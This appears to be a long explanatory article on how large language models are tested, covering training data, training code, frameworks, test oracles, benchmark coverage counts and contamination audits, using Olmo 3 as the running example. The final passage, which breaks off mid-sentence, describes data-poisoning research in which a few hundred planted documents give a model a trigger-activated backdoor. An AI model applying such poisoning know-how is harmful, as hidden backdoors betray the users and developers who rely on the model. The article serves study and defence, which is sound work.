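# What is tested in large language models: training data, code, finished models and fields of use

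## What a language model is made of and what testing it means

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next fragment is to follow a given piece of text. Software picks a fragment, appends it to the text and repeats the computation, building up an answer, a program or a letter. These likelihoods depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Testing such a model usually means asking it questions and grading the answers. For software engineers, testing also covers the data behind the weights, the code that computed them, and the shared software and machines on which that code ran.

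### From raw text to the user's screen

Most developers publish too little for an outsider to follow a model through all these stages. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, is an exception. According to its announcement *Olmo 3* (2025), anyone can download the training data, code, intermediate versions and final weights of the Olmo 3 models. Ai2 has since released newer models, and companies offer far stronger ones, but the stages are much the same.

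Development begins with the pretraining corpus, the text from which the network learns to predict. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the models of that name, describes a pool of about nine trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) from web pages, scientific PDFs, code repositories and other sources. The team removed duplicates, filtered for quality and drew a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from the pool. Software had already shaped this raw material. A program called olmOCR converted the PDFs to plain text, and any minus sign it dropped would be missing from the corpus.

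A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. For Olmo 3, Ai2 reused its previous model's tokenizer, which derives from OpenAI's cl100k.

The training program turns the numbers into a model. It consists of an objective (here, to give the actual next token a high probability), settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the code that makes the adjustments. Ai2's code, OLMo-core, runs on PyTorch, a software framework that many other projects also use. Ai2 ran the training on a cluster of Nvidia H100 processors. For the 32-billion-weight model, it used 512 of them for about nine and a half days and 1,024 for another 35. Two much shorter stages followed, one on harder material such as mathematics and code, the other on long documents.

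At this point the network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to do so. Olmo 3 Think 32B, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through three rounds of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues first trained it on about 2.25 million worked examples, many of them written by other developers' models. They then used 200,000 pairs of answers, each with a better answer from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family and a worse one from a very small Qwen model. In the last round, reinforcement learning, the network produced its own answers to about 105,000 prompts, each answer received a score, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

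Ordinary programs scored the answers to about four-fifths of those prompts by comparing a mathematical result with a reference, running generated code against test cases or checking whether an answer followed instructions. No such program exists for general conversation, so another language model, Qwen3 32B, gave each of those answers a score between 0 and 1. A model used this way is called a reward model. If it overrates long or flattering answers, the model being trained will learn to produce them.

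Training produces a file of weights, which a serving engine must load and run to generate text. Ai2's *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, the official description of the version just before reinforcement learning, gives commands for two engines, vLLM and SGLang. It also recommends how much randomness to allow in picking tokens and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The choice of engine can matter. During reinforcement learning, Ai2 used vLLM to generate answers and separate software to adjust the weights, and the two could compute different probabilities for the same token from the same weights. Ettinger and colleagues therefore added a correction factor to the training objective.

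Nor do the user's words reach the model alone. A template wraps them in markers and usually puts a system prompt in front, a text by the developer or by whoever built the application. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, a benchmark paper on overlong answers, has an odd example. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) prints the reasoning of a later version, Olmo 3.1 Think, for a prompt that consisted of the digit 1. Most of it concerns a system prompt that supposedly named the model as Ai2's assistant and asked for concise answers, none of which the user had typed. (Models also invent instructions, so the passage is no reliable copy of the prompt.)

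An application may also give the model tools, such as a search engine. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. Ai2 trained a related version, Olmo 3 Instruct, on examples of such requests. The user sees only the final output, for instance on Ai2's Playground web page.

### What counts as a bug, and where it can sit

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveys 144 papers and presents a scheme that predates today's language models but still fits them fairly well. It defines an ML bug as "any imperfection in a machine learning item" that makes the existing conditions differ from the required ones, and ML testing as "any activity designed to reveal machine learning bugs".

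By this definition, there is no bug without a requirement. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B got 30.9% on PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. That score is a measurement, and whether it reveals a bug depends on what somebody has decided the model must do. It is a failure for a quiz application but may not matter for a tool that only checks algebra.

The scheme sorts testing by four questions: how to test, where to look for the bug, for which property, and in which application. "How" covers the workflow, from choosing inputs to repairing the bugs they expose. The properties include correctness, robustness, fairness, privacy and efficiency, and the applications in 2019 included self-driving cars and machine translation. Suppose a team changes the numbers in a set of competition problems and checks Olmo's new answers against a new key. The team has chosen a method,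 a property (robustness) and an application (mathematics), but has not yet said where to look for the bug.

For that question Zhang and colleagues name three components. Data may be incomplete, unrepresentative, wrongly labelled or deliberately poisoned. The learning program, another name for the training program, may rest on a badly chosen algorithm or contain ordinary coding errors. And a framework may compute something wrongly for every project that relies on it. The finished model is not a component. It is what training makes out of all three. The artefacts of Olmo 3 fit into the scheme as follows, some of them poorly:

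| Artefact | Place in the 2019 scheme |
|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus, post-training data | Data |
| Tokenizer | No place of its own; it prepares the data |
| Objective, settings, training code | Learning program |
| PyTorch, vLLM | Framework (vLLM took part in training as well as in serving) |
| Hardware | Outside the survey, which deals with software |
| Reward model | No place of its own; a finished model at work inside another model's training |
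| Finished weights | Joint product of the components |
| System prompt, tools | None; the application adds them after training |

A failed test on the finished weights therefore does not show where the fault is. Zhang and colleagues call low accuracy "typically a composite effect" and add that errors can grow or shrink as they pass through the system. If Olmo gets a subtraction wrong, the cause may be a lost minus sign in the corpus, a mistake in a worked example, a wrong setting, a faulty routine in the framework or a checking program that rejected correct answers during reinforcement learning. The serving engine may also have cut the answer off too early, which would have nothing to do with training.

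In *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) count the places where a fault could be. They write that faults arise in the data or in the model, and in either case in the concept or in the implementation, and that n possible data faults and m possible model faults give n × m possible locations. This is slightly off, because there are only n + m single faults, and n × m is the number of pairs of one data fault and one model fault. Such pairs are still a concern. With 20 possible data faults and 30 possible model faults, a tester has 50 single faults and 600 pairs to consider.

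An experiment in the Olmo report shows how easily people can misidentify the cause of a low final score. A development version with 7 billion weights averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further training to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B lowered the average to 64.5, and anyone who saw only that figure would have blamed the answers. Ettinger and colleagues then paired the same kind of answers with much worse ones from the small Qwen model and trained the network to prefer the better of the two. The average rose to 72.9, so the answers were useful for teaching a preference but not for imitation. Finding this out took a second training run, which few people can afford at the scale of full pretraining.

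### Correctness and robustness as numbers

Correctness, for Zhang and colleagues, is the probability that a model gives the right output for an input it will meet in future. Nobody has the future inputs, so testers estimate the probability from a sample. The estimate is called empirical correctness:

$$\hat{E}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}\big(h(x_i) = y_i\big)$$

Here h is the model, x_i is one of m test inputs, h(x_i) is the model's output for it and y_i is the right answer. The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 if the output matches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A model that gets four out of five arithmetic problems right has an empirical correctness of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. Most benchmark scores are this fraction, written as a percentage. It is a good estimate only to the extent that the test inputs resemble what users will ask.

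The formula treats h(x_i) as one fixed output, but a language model that picks tokens partly at random may answer the same question differently each time. Ettinger and colleagues therefore ran every question from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, 32 times and averaged the results. They also repeated whole benchmarks three times on 14 models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a single model's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on average. Their report lists Olmo 3.1 Think's GPQA score as 57.5 in one table and 56.7 in another, a gap that chance alone could produce.

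Robustness measures how much correctness survives a disturbance:

$$r = E(S) - E(\delta(S))$$

E(S) is the correctness of the system S, and δ(S) is the same system after a change to any of its components. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but only 68 after typing errors are added to them. Then r = E(S) − E(δ(S)) = 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12. A robust system has an r close to zero, so a larger r means less robustness. Moving the same weights from one serving engine to another is also a δ, though few users would think of it as a disturbance.

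Because r compares totals, changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the example, 22 answers could have turned from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, and r would still be 0.12 even though 32 verdicts changed. A model that is always wrong also gets a perfect score of zero. A report of r should therefore include E(S) and, preferably, a count of the individual answers that changed.

### Deciding which answers are right

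Both formulas require a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which testers call a test oracle. The oracle can be an answer key, a program that runs test cases, a person or another model. Oracles are harder to find for machine learning than for most software, because people often build machine learning systems to answer questions whose answers they do not already know.

Testers can partly solve this problem by checking a relation between outputs, which Zhang and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle. Their example is a program that computes the sine function. Because sin(x) = sin(π − x), a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still run the program on 1 and on π − 1. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the program is faulty. Similarly, a language model should give the same answer to a word problem when only the names in it change. Such a check cannot catch a consistent error,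 so a sine program that returns 0 for every input passes.

Oracles can be faulty too. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of chat answers, Ettinger and colleagues got no valid score for a rival model called K2-V2 because their software could not parse the judging model's output. There is a less visible risk in their training data for code, where language models had produced many of the test cases and the solutions. The researchers kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests that it failed. This removes many bad tests, but when the solution was wrong and the test right, it deletes the test that would have exposed the mistake. The remaining tests are then used to determine rewards during training.

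### Before and after release

Offline testing takes place before a model goes into use. Testers set the requirements, collect or generate inputs, find an oracle, run the tests and report the bugs. After a repair, they test again to check that it works and has broken nothing else. Nearly all benchmark results come from offline tests.

Online testing checks the system while people use it. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is necessary because collected test data rarely represent future data fully, and because offline tests miss problems such as lost data and slow calls between parts of the system. One form is monitoring, which continuously checks that outputs stay within set limits. Another is the A/B test, which splits users into two groups, gives one the old model and the other the new, and compares how they respond. An A/B test measures behaviour such as clicks or reading time, and people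 may well click on a wrong answer that sounds confident. If the new model is introduced with a new system prompt, the test compares both changes at once, so it is again hard to tell which one caused any difference.

### Faults that raise no alarm

Some faults make a program stop, hang or print an error, while silent faults give wrong results and let it keep running. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that silent faults are much harder to find because a crash can be recognized in any program, but there is no general criterion for a wrong number. Each check therefore needs an oracle, a way to tell whether a result is correct, made for the specific operation.

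Some faults in training are silent, meaning that they raise no error. *TTrace* (2025) describes 11 past silent bugs in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two Nvidia libraries for training large models, and presents a tool for detecting such bugs. In some of the 11, an operation used outdated or wrongly scaled numbers, and training continued towards a less accurate model. The tool detected all 11, plus three previously unknown bugs that Nvidia confirmed. A defective processor can also cause silent faults by returning wrong results. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the size of the immediate disturbance is a poor guide to the harm. Some faults produced a large jump in the training error that soon faded. Others, in the calculations that determine which earlier tokens the network draws on, did more lasting damage, and an engineer who looks only for sudden jumps could miss them.

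Training also makes its own errors harder to detect. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that the learned weights have no oracle, because nobody knows the correct values, and that randomness in training can mask an error indefinitely. Such an error may somewhat lower the finished model's benchmark score, but without an error-free run for comparison, nobody can tell from the score that it should have been higher.

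## What published evaluations cover

A fault in a language model can come from its data, its training program, a framework or the application around it, so anyone planning tests will want to know which of these are already tested. A coverage table shows this, with a row for each artefact, a column for each property, and the number of known tests for each combination in the cells. Where the field of use matters, the cells can be divided by field. For example, Ai2's AIME runs tested a finished model for correctness in mathematics.

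Counting published evaluations requires a unit, such as papers, benchmarks or tools, and a rule for what to include. A paper on both robustness and fairness belongs in two cells, so the cell counts may add up to more than the number of papers. A zero suggests that no tests of a given kind exist only if the search could have found them.

### The record before language models

Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the 144 papers in their survey tested each property. Correctness accounts for 38.7%, robustness and security for 26.8%, and fairness for 12.0%. These shares match 55, 38 and 17 papers out of 142, so the count seems to leave out two papers. Interpretability, efficiency, privacy and model relevance (whether a learning algorithm is more complex than its data require) have fewer than six papers each.

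The imbalance between types of learning is even larger. Of the 144 papers, 119 tested supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Three tested unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, and one tested reinforcement learning. Lack of interest in reinforcement learning can't explain this, since the term had 2.56 million hits on Google Scholar, against 1.61 million for "supervised learning". At the time, the gap mostly affected game-playing programs and robots. Reinforcement learning is now a regular part of post-training for language models, such as Olmo 3 Think.

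Zhang and colleagues left out papers on ordinary accuracy measurement because they considered that subject mature, so their 38.7% is not comparable with the share of correctness tests in a current benchmark collection. They count papers by the property tested but not by the component tested, although they describe work on data, learning programs and frameworks separately.

### A first snapshot of language models

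In *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models*, Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024) applied the 2019 scheme to language models. They looked at two literature reviews, one benchmark collection, five testing tools and one internet forum, mostly as these stood in early 2024, and expected their snapshot to go out of date soon.

The two reviews cover work on test inputs, oracles, robustness, fairness and trustworthiness, and on fields from medicine to personality testing. They also describe a new concern within correctness, which is that models invent plausible falsehoods ("hallucination").

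The benchmark collection was OpenCompass, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Hudson and colleagues chose because it had the most stars (users' bookmarks) of any such collection on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of its 76 benchmarks, 74 tested correctness, one (CrowS-Pairs) tested fairness and one (AdvGLUE) tested robustness. None tested privacy, security, efficiency or interpretability. The researchers point out that such benchmarks did exist elsewhere, so their absence reflects what a popular collection offered more than what the whole field did.

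The five tools were LangChain Evals, Giskard, promptfoo, TruLens-Eval and DeepEval. Hudson and colleagues read their documentation without running them. All five could check whether an answer was right, but none tested training data, training code or frameworks. The researchers attribute the missing data and code tests to users usually not knowing what a model's training corpus contained. Someone who rents a model over the internet can test little besides its answers. None of the tools helped users skip redundant tests, although each test requires running the model.

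To study practice, Hudson and colleagues searched 11,344 threads from March 2023 to January 2024 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models themselves. Testing terms appeared in about 0.8% of the threads. "Unit test", a check of one small piece of a program, appeared 38 times and "toxicity" 29 times. "Test oracle" never appeared, and the five tools were mentioned twice in total.

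The 0.8% measures vocabulary, so it would be misleading to read it as the share of users who test. The researchers' listed search terms do not include "benchmark". One user they quote ran a systematic test, whatever the user calls it, trying every combination of a set of prompts, models and settings and rating each output on a four-point scale. The denominator is also a little uncertain, because the paper gives 15,209 posts and 11,344 threads, but a footnote has more threads than posts.

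A later study, *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and Stuart-Verner, 2025), analysed accounts of testing in 99 reports by university students who had built and deployed applications on top of language models. The students tried things out by hand, wrote unit tests for the ordinary code and reworded their prompts until the results improved. They tested the application, as one would expect of people who had not trained the model. Professional teams may test differently.

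### A finished model in the training program's place

Hudson and colleagues write that research on language models has focused on "learning program testing, i.e., testing trained LLMs". This wording equates the training code with the model it helps to produce, but Zhang and colleagues distinguish them.

All five tools test the answers of trained models, so they do learning program testing by Hudson and colleagues' definition. Yet their paper lists learning program testing among the topics that no tool addresses, apparently using the term in its older sense.

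The mix-up is understandable, because the 2019 scheme doesn't list the finished model as a component, and testing the model does provide indirect evidence about the code behind it. But it makes a coverage table misleading. Suppose a training library scales some numbers wrongly, as in the silent bugs that TTrace was built to catch, and the resulting model scores 71% on a benchmark when it should have scored 74%. Under Hudson and colleagues' wording, the table would show the "learning program" as tested, although nobody has examined the code and nobody could detect the bug from the 71% score alone. Giving the finished model its own row would fix this.

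### The same sources in 2026

OpenCompass has grown a great deal since then. In August 2026 its official list of supported datasets, *数据集统计* ("dataset statistics"), had 229 rows, including a few repeats. Ten are labelled "Safety" and one "Reasoning / Robustness". An older English version, *Dataset Statistics*, has 185 rows, nine of them under "Safety". The collection has therefore expanded mainly in fields such as science, mathematics and code.

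A direct comparison with the 74 out of 76 would be unreliable because OpenCompass uses different labels from Hudson and colleagues. It puts CrowS-Pairs and AdvGLUE under "Safety", together with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that could equally count as a correctness test. No row is for testing training data, training code or a framework. Two newer entries, RewardBench and RMB, test reward models, which extends coverage beyond models that answer users.

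The platform's design helps explain the remaining gaps. *OpenCompass* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that loads a model, prompts it and scores the replies. The paper divides the usual objects of evaluation into base models, which have only had pretraining, and chat models, which have also had post-training. A corpus does not reply to prompts, so testing one would take a different kind of program.

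Their description also shows how much a score can depend on the oracle. In one mode, fixed rules check every answer, and a language model then rechecks only the answers that the rules rejected. This gives credit for correct answers in an unexpected format, but it can only raise the score, because the model never rechecks wrong answers that the rules accepted.

DeepEval, one of the five tools, has broadened its scope. Its current documentation describes testing at three levels: the final result, the whole sequence of steps that an agent took, and each individual step. It also covers security testing through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. All three levels require a running application, so the tool now tests more of the application but still doesn't test the training program.

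### A map of 14,767 papers

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) provides the largest count so far, mapping 14,767 papers that introduce or substantially update a benchmark or another reusable test. Wang used software for most of the reading because there were too many papers to read by hand.

Wang started with 1,153,355 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2022 and August 2026. A simple classifier ranked each month's papers by title, abstract and subject, and Wang kept roughly the top 15%, or 173,032 papers. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, then screened the abstracts. It classified 16,428 papers as clearly offering a reusable test for language models and another 25,079 as uncertain, which Wang set aside. The same model then processed the full texts of the 16,428 papers, checked again whether each one qualified and filled in seven fields, including the type of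 system tested, the setup and the source of the score. A paper could get several labels in one field.

Wang checked a random sample of 100 included papers and found that 99 belonged. The check for missed papers was weaker. None of 200 papers from the 980,323 that the classifier had discarded qualified, but a sample of that size cannot rule out that about 1.5% of the discarded papers did. That would be nearly 15,000 papers, as many as the whole map contains, though this is a rough upper limit and the true number may be far smaller. Wang did not measure how often the model filled in the seven fields correctly.

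The main changes, comparing January to August of each year, are these:

| Share of papers with this feature | 2024 (1,683 papers) | 2026 (5,734 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests agents, which act through tools or in an environment | 9.0% | 28.3% |
| Interactive: what happens next depends on the system's actions | 9.5% | 28.2% |
| Fixed set of tasks or starting points | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| A language model scores the output | 25.8% | 40.3% |
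| Running code or checking the environment gives the score | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| Comparison with a reference answer or a standard metric | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| People judge the output directly | 9.8% | 4.7% |

Interactive tests can still use fixed tasks. Wang's example is Asuka-Bench, which gives every system the same 50 web-development tasks but lets an agent revise its work after feedback from a browser.

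The share of papers with human judges fell from 9.8% to 4.7%, but their number rose from about 165 to about 270 while the total number of papers more than tripled. The fall in share is also small enough for coding errors to matter. Wang calculated what would happen if up to 5% of the labels in each year were wrong, all in the least favourable direction. The increases in agents, interactive tests and scoring by language models would remain. Under the same assumption, the share with human judges could have risen from 4.8% to 9.7%.

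One might suspect that scoring by language models became more common only because agents did, since an agent's work is often hard to compare with an answer key. Wang tested this by splitting the increase into two parts:

$$\Delta R=\sum_g \bar{r}_g\,\Delta w_g+\sum_g \bar{w}_g\,\Delta r_g$$

R is the share of all papers that use a language model as a scorer. The group g is either papers that test agents or all other papers. For each group, w is its share of all papers, and r is the share of its papers that use such scoring. Δ marks the change from 2024 to 2026, and a bar marks the average of the two years. The first sum is the effect of having more agent papers, and the second is the effect of changes in how often papers within each group use such scoring.

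The share of papers using language models as judges, r, rose from 26.3% to 44.0% among agent papers and from 25.7% to 38.8% among the others. The two groups started at similar rates, so the shift of papers from one to the other (the first sum) accounts for only 0.6 of the total rise of 14.5 percentage points. Increases within the groups (the second sum) account for the other 13.9. Researchers turned to language models as judges for all kinds of tests, so the reliability of these judges is a general concern.

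Despite its size, the map cannot show how much anyone tests data or frameworks, because it includes only papers that offer a test that scores or ranks language models, or agents and robots built around them. Wang excluded papers that only release training data, papers whose tests also score other kinds of system, and papers that present new auditing methods without new test material. These rules would exclude a program that searches a corpus for wrong labels, as well as TTrace, which checks a training run. None of the seven fields records a property such as privacy or robustness, though Wang does count fields of use and languages.

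### The coverage table filled in

The following table lists the published counts. Their units differ from row to row, so the numbers in a column cannot be added or compared.

| Artefact | Correctness | Robustness | Fairness | Other properties | Source and unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older machine learning systems, components not separated | 38.7% | 26.8%, including security | 12.0% | Fewer than 6 papers each | Zhang and colleagues: 144 papers |
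| Finished model | 74 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Hudson and colleagues: 76 benchmarks |
| Finished model, alone or as an agent | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Wang: 14,767 papers |
| Reward model | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | OpenCompass: 2 of 229 rows |
| Training data, training program, frameworks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Hudson and colleagues: 5 tools |
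| Training data, training program, frameworks | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Wang: 14,767 papers |

The last two rows draw on five tools for testing answers and on a count that excluded tests of the artefacts in those rows, so they don't prove that such testing is neglected. TTrace and the other studies of silent faults are published tests of these artefacts, but none of the counts since 2019 includes them.

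### Three meanings of "untested"

"Untested" can mean that nobody has tested an artefact, which is hard to establish. In the counts above, the best evidence of such a gap is the single paper on reinforcement learning, because Zhang and colleagues searched unusually hard. They ran 81 keyword searches, followed up references and wrote to the authors they cited, whose replies added 35 papers to the 109 already found. Without those replies, the survey would have missed almost a quarter of its papers, so it is risky to infer a gap from a keyword search. Even this search covered only work published up to mid-2019.

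Someone may also have tested the artefact privately. A company can check its corpus and training code every day without publishing anything about it, and Wang explicitly does not claim to cover private tests. Outsiders often lack the access to find out, but a customer can ask for the records. Until someone provides them, the accurate entry is "unknown".

A test may also be public but appear in a literature that evaluators do not read. Of the 144 papers from 2019, 38.2% appeared at software engineering venues and 19.4% at artificial intelligence venues. The two fields are still divided. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys research that tests language models for robustness, fairness and other properties. This research uses what software engineers call metamorphic testing, which checks relations between outputs, as in the sine example above.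 Hudson and colleagues searched their Reddit threads for "metamorphic test" and found no mention, although a benchmark that changes the names in word problems uses the same idea.

Research on testing agents has a similar problem. To map it, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, had to combine five "partially disconnected" literatures, ranging from software testing to regulatory guidance. They found 262 papers, of which 105 mainly concern behaviour and 14 concern whether a system remains acceptable over long periods and after updates. Wang's map has 1,624 papers with tests for agents from just eight months of 2026. The two studies used different databases, dates and inclusion rules, and neither number is the true size of the field. Mirto and colleagues define a "gap" as a topic with few papers. They did not assess the papers' quality, so the 14 could be more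 useful than the 105.

A blank cell should therefore come with a note on where someone looked for tests. For training code, finding no test among benchmarks is weak evidence that none exists. The evidence is much stronger if the search also covered software engineering venues, using terms such as "silent bug" and "fuzzing" (feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs), and if the developer has answered a direct question about its own tests.

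## Testing the training data

The published counts give almost no information about tests of training data, but engineers were checking datasets long before large language models existed. Some of their methods still work on text from the web, and researchers have had to find replacements for those that don't.

### From tables to free text

Engineers training a model on a table of a bank's past loans can write a schema that lists each column's type and permitted values. Age, for instance, must be a whole number from 18 to 120. Software flags every row that breaks a rule. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), by Eric Breck and colleagues at Google, describes a system that checks new data against a schema and also compares the training data with the live data the model receives in use. The comparison catches faults that the schema misses. If the table contains yearly incomes and the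 live application sends monthly ones, every value is a valid number, but the live incomes are about a twelfth of what they should be.

A data linter looks for entries that are allowed but suspicious, such as numbers stored as text. Engineers can also write unit tests for a dataset, for example with Amazon's Deequ library. Each test is a fixed condition, such as "no customer number occurs twice", that software checks whenever the data change.

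Most of these checks are of little use on trillions of words of free text. A page of false medical advice passes a type check because it is a valid string of characters. Sentences have no permitted range of values, and nobody can list the ones that are missing. Schemas still work for post-training data, which have fields. A program can check that every preference pair contains two different answers, though later code may format or mask them wrongly.

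The comparison with live data survives in a coarse form. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared corpora with benchmarks by word frequency alone:

$$UCE(Q,P) = -\sum_{w} Q(w)\,\log_2 P(w)$$

Q(w) is the word w's share of all words in the benchmark, and P(w) is its share in the corpus. Suppose a benchmark consists only of the words "acid" and "rain", in equal numbers. In one corpus "acid" makes up 1/8 of all words and "rain" 1/2, so UCE = ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 bits. In another the shares are 1/32 and 1/8, so UCE = ½ × 5 + ½ × 3 = 4 bits, which means the first corpus matches the benchmark more closely.

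When Kim and colleagues trained models with 3.36 billion weights on three corpora, corpora with lower UCE gave higher accuracy on each of eight benchmarks. They also selected the fifth of DCLM, a large web corpus, that best matched seven benchmarks. A model with 1.34 billion weights trained on this selection averaged 62.5% on those seven, against 58.9% for one trained on a random selection, while the average on four other benchmarks hardly changed. A high score can therefore be partly due to a training corpus that happens to use the test's vocabulary. UCE did not rank corpora correctly for grammar, arithmetic or non-English benchmarks, and it cannot distinguish a true sentence from a false one made of the same words.

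### Duplicates and copied test questions

Web text contains many copies of the same licences, news reports and product descriptions. A model trains on every copy, so a repeated passage gets more weight than anyone intended and the model is more likely to reproduce it word for word. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) applied an existing test for verbatim recall to models with known training data. The test mainly flagged repetitive, template-like text such as code, which fits earlier evidence that most of the text models reproduce verbatim is duplicated in their training data.

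Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can compute a short fingerprint of each document and look for identical ones. To find near-copies, it can compare the short word sequences in two documents. If two pages contain 120 different five-word sequences between them and have 90 in common, their similarity is 90/120 = 0.75. The tester chooses how similar two documents must be to count as copies. If this threshold is too low, the program deletes successive versions of a law, and if it is too high, lightly edited copies remain. A corpus of 630 million documents has about 200 quadrillion possible pairs, so software compares only documents whose fingerprints suggest a resemblance.

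A test question in the training data is a more specific problem, known as contamination. A model that has seen the question and its answer may score well without being able to solve similar ones. The usual check looks for 13 consecutive words that a benchmark item and a training document have in common. Take this item:

"Maria has 12 pens and gives 5 to Tom. How many pens does Maria have left?"

Without punctuation it has 16 words and so contains 16 − 13 + 1 = 4 sequences of 13 words. The first runs from "Maria" to "does", and the last from the first "pens" to "left". Now suppose the corpus contains these two documents:

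- "Maria has 12 pens and gives 5 to Tom. How many pens are left? 7." The first 12 words match, but the thirteenth is "are" instead of "does". The check finds nothing, although the document gives away the answer.
- "Maria has 20 pens and gives 5 to Tom. How many pens does Maria have left? 15." The last 13 words of the item all appear in order, so the check reports a match, although this is a different problem with a different answer.

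A match is a reason to look at the document. The model may still have seen an item that has no match, because the test misses translations, paraphrases and any item shorter than 13 words.

Kim and colleagues ran this check for 12 benchmarks with 303,139 items, using samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora. For nine benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample. The highest share was 11.25%, for BoolQ in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about passages that the model is given during the test, so finding a passage in the corpus does not reveal the answer. The percentages would probably be higher for the complete corpora, since a million documents are a small part of them.

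Finding out whether contamination changes scores takes a separate experiment. Zhang and colleagues point out that a training program can be used to test the data, and Kim and colleagues used one in this way. They searched all 630 million documents of DCLM, removed every one that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark item (0.13%, or roughly 800,000 documents) and trained models with 1.34 billion weights from scratch on 70 billion tokens. They did this for three ways of selecting documents. After the removal, average accuracy on seven benchmarks went from 58.3% to 58.8% with random selection, from 62.4% to 62.2% with selection by word frequency, and from 59.4% to 59.9% with an older selection method. Differences of this size also occur between training runs on the same data.

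So copied test text did not noticeably inflate these scores. This is good evidence for small models that saw each document about once. Larger models generally memorize more, and some developers repeat their best data several times, so the result may not hold for those models. Kim and colleagues go too far in concluding that a model trained on the cleaned data "cannot have memorized the items", because the cleaning would not have removed a document like the first one about Maria.

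### Contamination audits without the corpus

Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data, so Lau and colleagues designed an audit that needs only the dataset in question, such as a benchmark, and the model's output. A few excerpts from the dataset help a model predict the rest if it was not trained on that dataset, but are more likely to worsen its predictions if it has memorized the text.

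The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document and records the next token it produces. Then the auditor puts excerpts from three similar documents in front and tries again. At most positions the result stays the same. Where it changes, the excerpts have either helped (a wrong token became right) or hurt (a right token became wrong). The score amounts to the share of changes that hurt:

$$S = \frac{\text{hurt}}{\text{helped} + \text{hurt}}$$

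For a patent text that a small open model had seen in training, the excerpts helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, so S = 11/13 ≈ 0.85. For a 2025 patent, too recent for the model to have seen, they helped at 10 and hurt at 1, so S = 1/11 ≈ 0.09.

Only about a tenth of positions change, so Lau and colleagues test 16 promising ones per document, chosen from words that also occur in the excerpts. With 100 documents and two queries per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models with known training data, it separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 0.952. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Three older methods that also use only the output reached between 0.56 and 0.73. However, the unseen datasets were newer, and some of the difference may come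 from their content or style.

The method fails on closed models, which most auditors would want to test. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did not continue the text. Without the excerpts, 93% of their replies were in the voice of an assistant, and the right token appeared at only about 1% of positions. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, V3 and V4-Pro, gave usable output, but datasets they had very probably seen scored about the same as texts from 2026. The weights of these three models are public, but Lau and colleagues reached them through commercial interfaces. MMLU, a widely copied collection of exam questions, scored no higher than the 2026 texts on any of the five models.

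MMLU may still have been in their training data. A strong model predicts so much text correctly on its own that few predictions change, and the score then depends on a handful of positions. The auditor must also be able to write the start of the model's answer, which some providers no longer allow for newer models. For now, an auditor can conclude very little from a low score on a closed model, and even a high score could not prove that the developer trained on a particular dataset.

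### Planted documents

Some faults in the data are deliberate. In a poisoning attack, somebody plants documents that give the model a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, which often appears only after a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests of the finished model will probably miss it because they do not contain the phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker has to control a certain percentage of the corpus, as earlier studies had assumed. That would make large models hard to poison. The team came mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, planting 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They chose a backdoor that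 made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

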